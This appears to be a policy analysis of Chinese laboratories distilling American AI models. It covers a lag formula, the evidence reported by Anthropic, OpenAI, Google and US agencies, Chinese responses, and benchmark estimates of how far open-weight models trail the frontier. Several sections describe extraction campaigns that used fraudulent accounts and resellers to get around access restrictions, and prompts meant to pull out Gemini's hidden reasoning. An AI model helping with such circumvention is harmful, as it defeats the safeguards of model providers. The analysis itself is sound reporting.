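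The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet when people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, they preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

These cases are hard to combine because Olmo needed less training text while the mini models needed fewer weights, and neither reduction converts neatly into a number of chips. OpenAI could also use its teacher models' full probabilities, while a rival would have only their text. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) argues that a student model's errors compound over long tasks. If so, "several-fold" is too high an estimate for AI agents that work for hours. Epoch AI itself doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage, though it expects distillation to cover a good part of one.

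### From compute to months

A simple formula turns these ratios into a lag. The numbers here are an illustration, not a measurement. Effective compute is the amount of training computation multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. Suppose that:

- the leader's effective compute grows $g$-fold a year;
- the follower has $1/k$ of the leader's compute;
- distillation multiplies the follower's efficiency by $m$.

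The follower then has $m/k$ of the leader's effective compute. If equal effective compute produces equally capable models, the follower is where the leader was $L$ years ago, with

$$g^{L} = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{\ln(k/m)}{\ln g}$$

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute ($k = 10$), the lag in months is:

| Yearly growth of the leader's effective compute | No distillation ($m = 1$) | $m = 3$ | $m = 5$ |
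|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12.0 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 19.9 | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| 2.6-fold | 28.9 | 15.1 | 8.7 |

Tenfold growth a year is a fast assumption. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and its *Data Insights* puts the growth of overall AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. To reach tenfold, a company whose spending grew fourfold would also have to get 2.5 times as much out of each dollar every year, through cheaper computation and better methods. The lower rows leave out better methods, so they probably overstate the lag.

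When the frontier advances faster, the same gap in ability amounts to fewer months of lag, because the leader took less time to open it. A six-month lag behind a fast-moving frontier can therefore be a bigger handicap than a ten-month lag behind a slow-moving one.

Under the formula, distillation saves $\ln m / \ln g$ years however large the compute gap is. With $m = 3$ and $g = 10$, it saves 5.7 months, whether the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute or a hundredth. If the gap then grew from tenfold to twentyfold, the lag would rise from 6.3 months to 9.9. That 3.6-month increase would cancel more than half of the saving from distillation. To keep the lag from growing as the compute gap widens, the follower has to keep getting more out of distillation or become more efficient in some other way.

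Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. With a tenfold compute gap, the formula produces that lag if $m$ is about 2.6 at tenfold growth, or about 4.5 at fourfold growth. Those values are consistent with "several-fold" but don't confirm it, because clever engineering and copied methods would also shorten the lag, and the formula doesn't distinguish their effects from those of distillation.

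With $m = 10$ the formula gives no lag, which is impossible for a follower that relies on the leader's model. The follower has to wait for the model's release, then query it, sort the answers and train on them. Epoch AI takes three months as a plausible length for a new training run. The 3.6-month lag in the table would then leave about 18 days for everything else.

Updating an existing model is quicker than starting a new one. On Nathan Lambert's July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Florian Brand of the startup Prime Intellect says he thinks Z.ai now releases an improved version every month or two. Collecting the data needn't take long either. According to CNAS, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The minimum lag may therefore be a month or two for a skill that a developer can add late in training, and longer for one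 that requires a new base model.

### What could narrow the gap

CNAS argues that distillation also frees Chinese chips for other work, because American data centers generate the training text. A rough calculation suggests that this direct saving is small. A model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. A model the size of R1 would perform about $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations to write that many. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than 500 times as many. Even if the teacher used ten times as many weights per token, the follower would save computation equal to only about 2% of such a training run. The follower benefits far more from the research that made the teacher good enough to write those tokens.

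Using a rival's model to grade answers during reinforcement learning could shift more of the work to American chips. CNAS lists this as one of the main methods of distillation, but Lambert thinks it would be extremely expensive and too slow, since a large run involves tens of millions of attempts. The cost may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. Reading 30 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $3 million at the price Taboga lists for Claude Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens. Attempts ten times as long would cost $30 million, about a tenth of what MiniMax spent on research and development in half a year. His point about speed is stronger, because the training chips may sit idle while they wait for grades from a distant model.

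CNAS also expects gains to build on each other, because a developer can use the solutions its improved model produces to train the next one. Chinese rivals that distill the published model don't each have to repeat the same extraction.

Still, access to a strong open-weight model hasn't made catching up easy. Lambert and Brand point out that if distillation explained the success of Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi models, anyone could match them by training on their outputs. American startups have had that option with GLM, and Lambert describes the scores of Thinking Machines' first model as decent but below the frontier. Some of those startups may not have tried, and K3's weights weren't out when Lambert and Brand spoke. But the example suggests that most of the difficulty is in what a laboratory does with the data.

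### What could widen it anyway

Leading developers can refuse to release their best models, or sell them only to selected customers. Brand expects more of this, citing Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, warned in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Followers can't query a model that is withheld from them, so each month it is withheld adds a month to their minimum lag, and comparisons of published models won't show this delay.

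However, a company that kept its best models to itself for long would give up some of the income that pays for its lead in chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice what it spent on compute and infrastructure.

AI could also speed up the leaders' own research. In April, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Epoch AI found that by October, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was doubling roughly every month. That figure measures how much they use the agents, not how much faster they work. Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research, and MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. But a company with ten times the chips can run many more agents, and it can use models that no outsider has.

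China's chip supply may also fall further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei, which makes China's Ascend AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. American chip exports could ease the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million Nvidia H200 chips exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

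There are signs that the compute shortage is easing for Chinese laboratories. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, said in August that a large cluster of Chinese-made chips would soon come online (第一财经, *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人*, 2026). Lambert believes Chinese laboratories' access to restricted chips, through smuggling or data centers in countries such as Malaysia, increased massively in the six to nine months before July 2026. Brand says they also have fewer users to serve and can put more of their chips into training. But that advantage is shrinking. Customers' use of Z.ai's models, measured in tokens, grew more than fortyfold in the first half of 2026.

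Anthropic's compute spending rose 3.8-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while research and development spending rose 2.4-fold at MiniMax and 1.3-fold at Z.ai. If effective compute grew at those rates and nothing else changed, MiniMax would fall about four months further behind each year and Z.ai about nine. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed better than budgets alone would have suggested. It was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines scores from many tests, until K3 overtook it, and it was only about five points below the best closed model.

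### Whether a follower can overtake its teacher

Epoch AI thinks invention is the only way of stretching limited compute that offers a chance of passing the leader. Distillation can help indirectly by bringing a laboratory close to the leader, so that it needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead. A follower can also take the lead in one area first, as K3 did in front-end coding. But every model to top Epoch AI's combined index since 2023 has been American.

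Lambert credits most of Chinese laboratories' progress to their own work. He accepts that they use American models to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning, and thinks this gains them "a few months on a specific domain". In his view the benefit is shrinking because reinforcement learning, where models now acquire their strongest skills, takes up a growing share of training. Even the fine-tuning takes expertise. Researchers built the best open collection of reasoning examples with QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and many have tried and failed to improve on it with stronger teachers. Lambert says he doesn't know whether reasoning traces from Claude would make his own institute's models smarter.

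He had expected the cost of training to leave open models further behind, and now suspects that Chinese companies get more for their money. Salaries are lower, and Brand describes teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who concentrate on a single model. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it also helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. Moonshot would lose that advantage if it took the lead, because it would then have to pay for its own failed experiments.

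Lambert and Brand both have a stake in open models, and Lambert opposes new measures against distillation, while CNAS is campaigning for them. The two men and CNAS interpret some of the same facts differently. CNAS notes that China has few companies selling expert-written data and practice environments for AI training, and suspects that Chinese laboratories rely on the outputs of American models instead. When Lambert and Brand visited the laboratories in April, they also noticed that the laboratories seemed to buy little outside data. By July, they were hearing of new Chinese companies selling it. If that business grows, Chinese developers will have less need to distill American models.

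The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about policy. A saving of three months corresponds to $m \approx 1.8$ if the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year. That is less than Epoch AI's "several-fold", and Lambert expects a saving of this size only in particular skills. With $m = 1.8$ and a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower would still be nine months behind and would need better methods of its own or more chips to get closer.

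## What is known about Chinese developers' use of American model outputs

American AI companies can count the requests that reach their servers and often trace them to a sender, but they can't see what the sender does with the answers. Nearly all public information about Chinese distillation comes from these companies or the U.S. government. There is good evidence that several Chinese laboratories collected the outputs of American models in bulk, but much weaker evidence of how much this improved their own models.

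### What the American companies saw

Suspicion began soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained the model partly on ChatGPT's outputs, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions through third-party routing services and unauthorized resellers. It could observe the accounts, routes and requests, but had to infer that the answers were used to train a DeepSeek model.

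DeepSeek's researchers told the referees reviewing the R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Readers can't check this because DeepSeek didn't publish the training data with the paper. The denial also doesn't rule out that R1's base model picked up ChatGPT's writing from ordinary web pages without DeepSeek intending it.

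Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini models reveal their full reasoning instead of a summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks in languages other than English, so Google thought someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in those languages. Google said it recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

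Google blamed attempts to distill Gemini on researchers and private companies "all over the world" and didn't name a company or country. Later accounts have been less clear about this. CNAS notes at the start of its paper that Google identified no one, but later credits Google, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, with tracing campaigns to particular Chinese entities "with high confidence". Google's report is good evidence that people try to distill Gemini, but it doesn't show which Chinese companies do.

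Anthropic gave by far the most detail. Its February 23 report attributes more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other American companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic published its grounds for blaming each laboratory but not the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check its account against them.

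The three laboratories sought different kinds of output from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on programming and software tool use. Moonshot also collected outputs on data analysis, images and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek asked for reasoning, grades on other answers, and inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted those replies to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

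Some of the 16 million exchanges may have had nothing to do with training. The laboratories bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts under false names, and one network mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it can tell distillation requests from the others because a distiller sends thousands of variations on the same narrow task. This method should work well for bulk collection but less well for a laboratory's programmers who use Claude to write code.

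In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of distilling Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter dated June 10 that attributes 28.8 million exchanges, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. Anthropic sent the letter to senators and White House officials and called the campaign the largest yet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The campaign lasted from April 22 to June 5, averaging 640,000 exchanges a day but only about 26 a day per account, which a single programmer could easily send.

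### How much text that comes to

Anthropic counted exchanges, but the value of a training set depends more on the amount and quality of its text. The usual estimate of the amount comes from Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He put the combined total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. To get this range, he multiplied their 16.4 million exchanges by an assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each and rounded the result.

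The table applies his assumption to each company. The last column compares the result with the amount of text DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Epoch AI has published two estimates of that amount, 4 billion tokens and 6.4 billion tokens, and CNAS quotes the second. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, so the estimates imply an average of 5,000 or 8,000 tokens per sample.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude (millions) | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption (billions) | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning text |
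|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 1.5–3.8 | 0.2–0.9 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 | 34–85 | 5–21 |
| MiniMax | 13 | 130–325 | 20–81 |
| Alibaba (April–June 2026) | 28.8 | 288–720 | 45–180 |

CNAS argues that even if the three companies in the February report had split the tokens, each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". CNAS cites 6.4 billion tokens for that data set, and equal shares would be 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude. The actual shares were far from equal, and DeepSeek's was smaller than that data set.

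Lambert expected the 150,000 exchanges that DeepSeek allegedly had with Claude in total to have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought a small team had probably run an experiment that much of the company didn't know about. DeepSeek's own work also suggests that 150,000 is a small number. To train just one grading model for R1, the company had V3 make at least 264,000 comparisons. However, DeepSeek may have collected far more outputs from OpenAI's or Google's models.

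The numbers for MiniMax and Moonshot are large compared with published training sets. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts Stanford's Alpaca set (2023) at about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 (2024) at 500 million and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) at 10 billion. Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to build, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and he thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable. By that measure, MiniMax collected enough from Claude to fill a very large fine-tuning set.

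The estimate could still be much too high. A programming agent works in many small steps and may write only a short command in any one of them. If Claude's average answer were 1,000 tokens long, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have received about 16 billion tokens, or three to four times R1's fine-tuning data. Developers also discard much of what they collect. Lambert says most distillation uses a model to process existing data, which takes many tokens and yields few worth training on.

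The published counts include only campaigns that the companies detected and disclosed, and CNAS thinks the true volume is probably far larger. Its estimate also includes 1 to 2.5 billion tokens for the campaign against Gemini, but if Google did protect the reasoning traces, the people behind that campaign didn't get the text they wanted.

### How quickly laboratories move to a new model

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. During the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. That switch alone doesn't prove that MiniMax was training on Claude's answers, because programmers also switch quickly to a better tool, and the NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for their own software work. Anthropic's better evidence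 is that the timing of the requests fitted MiniMax's public product plans.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote in July, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its K3 model.

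Moonshot released K3 shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out. *Kimi K2.7 Code Outshines Claude Fable 5 at 94% Lower Cost* (Ellis, 2026), published on June 17, describes a contest in which Fable 5 and an earlier Moonshot model designed web pages, so outsiders were using Fable 5 by then. Moonshot appears to have run the contest, in which case it already had some access to Fable 5. Twenty-nine days after the article appeared, Moonshot launched K3.

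In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert considers a month too short and concludes that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models. He is surely right about pre-training, which Moonshot must have begun well before June. But supervised fine-tuning comes late, and a laboratory that already has the prompts and the access can collect new answers in days. A month would have been enough to add some examples from Fable, though it would have left little time to test them.

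Lambert and the agencies may both be right, since Moonshot could have collected many of Fable 5's outputs without K3 gaining much from them. When Moonshot launched K3, it admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and Fable 5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

### Problems in the agencies' advisory

The September advisory makes the broadest accusation so far. It adds StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies that Anthropic had accused, and calls distillation the "critical core" of how all six develop models. The agencies say they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can collect a lot of text that does little for its model, so scale alone doesn't show that distillation was critical. The top of Lambert's range, 400 billion tokens, is about 300 billion words, while Toner (2026),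 in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts frontier companies' text collections at several trillion words. CNAS argues that a small amount of well-chosen text can matter more than its size suggests, but in that case the volume doesn't show how much it mattered.

The advisory's most specific evidence is a list of the American models each company used, but the list for DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available outside the American companies by then. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after the period the agencies give.

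The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, and some developers suspected at the time that it had used Gemini, according to FDD. It also kept the V3 name for a series of models ending with V3.2 in December 2025, which could have drawn on all twelve models on the list. This reading explains the list, though the period would still have to run to the end of 2025. It doesn't explain why the advisory explicitly includes the original R1. OpenAI initially suspected that DeepSeek had extracted hidden reasoning, but the list omits o1, the OpenAI model with hidden reasoning at the time.

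The dates also weaken the agencies' criticism of the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek gave in its V3 technical report of December 2024. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But DeepSeek could have used few of the listed models by then, and the data would have been cheap to buy. Even at $50 per million tokens, 6.4 billion tokens would have cost $320,000. The figure is a poor measure of what it takes to build such a model mainly because it covers the training run but not the research behind it. If V3 relied on American outputs, one could also add a share of the American companies' research, but those companies, not DeepSeek, would have borne that cost.

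The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could use without deceiving anyone. It also includes the same Google image generator twice, under its official name, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, and its nickname, Nano Banana. Perhaps these entries appear because the agencies obtained a record of every model that Moonshot's systems could call and included them all. That would fit Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models. If so, a model's presence on the list shows that Moonshot had access to it, but not necessarily that Moonshot trained on its outputs.

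None of this clears the companies, and the claims about other laboratories have more plausible dates. The agencies say that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 for programming and customer-service dialogue in late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter, and that StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, according to the advisory, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies, OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agree, but their accounts may not be fully independent. American laboratories have reportedly shared information on distillation since April, and the agencies may have relied partly on the same data.

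The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that being aware of a campaign is different from directing it.

### How China has responded

The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about Anthropic's letter, and none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek's statement to the *Nature* referees, made before any of the 2026 accusations, is a rare case of a developer addressing the use of American model outputs.

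Chinese officials have been more outspoken. The embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's April memorandum as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After Kratsios accused Moonshot, the Commerce Ministry gave a longer answer, available in English as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It said Washington had ignored both the very short time between American and Chinese releases and the Chinese models that already led the world in some areas.

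The argument about timing somewhat weakens the claim that K3 owed much to Fable 5. It is less convincing as a general defense, because a laboratory can distill each American model as it is released and so have a steady supply of recent data for training its next model. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that companies in both countries commonly use distillation.

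In *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), scholars at Fudan University accept that distillation can be a shortcut but deny that it explains China's progress. They argue that a developer can't learn an efficient model design from another model's answers, and that Chinese companies have made some of their best contributions in design. DeepSeek's published methods for reducing the memory and computation that a model needs are good examples, since anyone can see how they work. The scholars also list mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, but Google researchers were using it years before DeepSeek existed.

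The scholars also accuse the Americans of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the early open models Alpaca and Vicuna on text from OpenAI's models, and nobody in Washington called it theft. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. They note that courts haven't clearly decided whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, likewise describes what the American companies found as a breach of contract. She thinks trade-secret law might apply if distillation let a company recreate a rival's training data.

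Another of their examples fits less well. In March 2026 the American company behind the programming tool Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers found out from a name in the software's responses, and one of the company's co-founders then admitted it. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

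The Fudan scholars also predict that American measures against distillation could leave a short-term "gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data" and raise the cost of the last stages of training. This would happen only if developers were using American outputs in those stages. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a colleague at Fudan, as saying that "Chinese AI companies must break free from their reliance on shortcuts." A former engineer at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice was widespread.

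### How much the data mattered

Cost and a lack of data keep outsiders from running the decisive experiment, which is to train a model once with the American outputs and once without them. Training costs are rising and will exceed $1 billion by 2027, according to an Epoch AI projection that CNAS cites. The outputs are scattered among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the cloud companies that resell their models, and even someone with a complete set of logs couldn't tell which answers a laboratory kept.

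It is also unclear what the second run should contain. If MiniMax had lost access to Claude, it would have replaced Claude's answers by paying people to write examples, generating them with its own model, or distilling another Chinese model. Simply removing Claude's answers would therefore exaggerate what MiniMax gained from them. The result also might not apply for long. CNAS notes that an American model used to grade 10,000-token solutions probably has a very different effect from one used to grade 10-million-token solutions.

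CNAS infers a benefit from the companies' behavior, arguing that skilled, well-funded companies in fierce competition would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they ran such campaigns for no gain. This is reasonable, but the campaigns may have cost so little that a modest improvement would have justified them. At $50 per million tokens, the highest estimate of MiniMax's usage comes to about $16 million, around a twentieth of what the company spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

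Chinese models have sometimes introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert explains this as a side effect of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model picks up phrases that its teacher model often uses. He takes it as a sign that laboratories have obtained reasoning traces from Claude by getting around the limits of its service. But Claude's answers are now widespread online, so a model could also learn the phrase from ordinary web pages. These introductions are therefore stronger evidence that the training data included Claude's text than that the developer put it there on purpose.

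Lambert, who credits most Chinese progress to the laboratories' own work, thinks distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. The laboratory can then use a frontier model's answers as a first set of training examples, though it still has most of the work to do. In February he thought Claude's skill as an agent made it more useful for distillation than earlier versions, but he expected other models to catch up within months.

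Toner told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese distillation, and she took a similar view of its importance. She thought it clearly helped Chinese developers somewhat but was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so closely. She considered several other factors at least as important, including the ability of Chinese engineers and the theft of secrets by other means. The accusations against Alibaba and the claims about K3 came after her testimony, but they added evidence that Chinese developers had collected model outputs and little about how much this helped them.

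Chinese laboratories probably differ in how much they depend on American outputs. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on the technology blog Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's newsletter), argues that only some of them need to distill. It argues that losing the ability to do so would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax than for big technology companies with plenty of their own data. Yet Anthropic attributes the largest campaign, 28.8 million requests to Claude in six weeks, to Alibaba, one of the biggest of those companies. If Anthropic is right, Alibaba sought Claude's answers on this scale even though it may have been able to manage without them.

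## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag in time. The lag is the date an open-weight model comes out minus the date a closed model first reached its score:

$$L = t_{\text{open}} - \min\{\,t_c : s_c \ge s_{\text{open}}\,\}$$

Here $t_{\text{open}}$ and $s_{\text{open}}$ are the open-weight model's release date and score, and $t_c$ and $s_c$ are those of each closed model. The same comparison between Chinese and American models gives China's lag.

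Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337 on a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By the same measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

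The lag keeps growing after a release until a better open-weight model appears. None had appeared by December 3, 29 days after K3.1 Pro's release, so its lag had grown to 93 days. Analysts will therefore report different lags for the same model depending on whether they count back from its release or from the current date.

Small differences in score can also change the lag by months, because the top score among closed models rises in steps. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI gave Moonshot's K2.6 a score of 151.6 in April 2026. That is between GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November 2025. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro, K2.6 was five months behind. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, it would only have matched GPT-5, and its lag would have been more than eight months.

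Trends in the lag are just as sensitive to the choice of measure. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis' main index that reached zero on December 3. Raschka measured a three-month lag on that date, using a different index from the same company. Dborin had not believed the forecast. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months, and much of the models' overall improvement had come in coding.

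### Turning many tests into one score

Measuring the lag requires a single score for each model, but no single test stays useful for long. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the era when it was written. Some of the mathematics tests that the U.S. testing center CAISI still runs are now too easy. On one, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%.

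Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can link old tests to new ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses its simplest form. Each model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results, in this case from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The models don't all have to take the same tests. If some took both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is.

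CAISI reports capability on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A 200-point gain multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which raises a 50% success rate to 76% and a 10% rate to 26%, but a 90% rate only to 97%. Two models can therefore score almost the same on an easy test but far apart on a harder one.

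The ECI works on the same principle, but it also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Both methods assume that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all. A model with unusual strengths breaks this assumption, and its overall score then depends on which tests the evaluators included. CAISI fits a separate scale for cybersecurity, on which GLM-5.2 looks about two months closer to the frontier than it does overall.

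### The estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the gap to four months and 8 points in May 2026. The increase may be noise, since the 90% confidence interval for the newer figure ran from 7 to 11 points, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap*. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

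Epoch AI's estimates of the gap in months and in points don't quite match. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took more than eight months to close that gap, about twice the average lag. One possible reason is that the average gap in points includes the weeks between open-weight releases, when closed models pull ahead, while a lag measured at release doesn't.

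Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited in testimony to Congress. This average is longer than the open-weight lag partly because it covers earlier years, when the best open-weight models were often American. In Epoch AI's scores for mid-2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 128.1 points and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had 125.5.

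In April 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the U.S. frontier by eight months. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed until then, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two months later. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

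The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got similar results with its own cybersecurity tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. UK AISI also ran a longer test, The Last Ones, in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

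UK AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its unpublished tests of models from early and mid-2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported this as a shrinking gap. The range fits GLM-5.2 well but slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never been at the cyber frontier, so V4-Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks.

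Two other cyber estimates fall in the same range. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* describes a study of the length of tasks models can handle, which put Z.ai's GLM-5 5.7 months behind the frontier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of the ECI to assess GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newest model.

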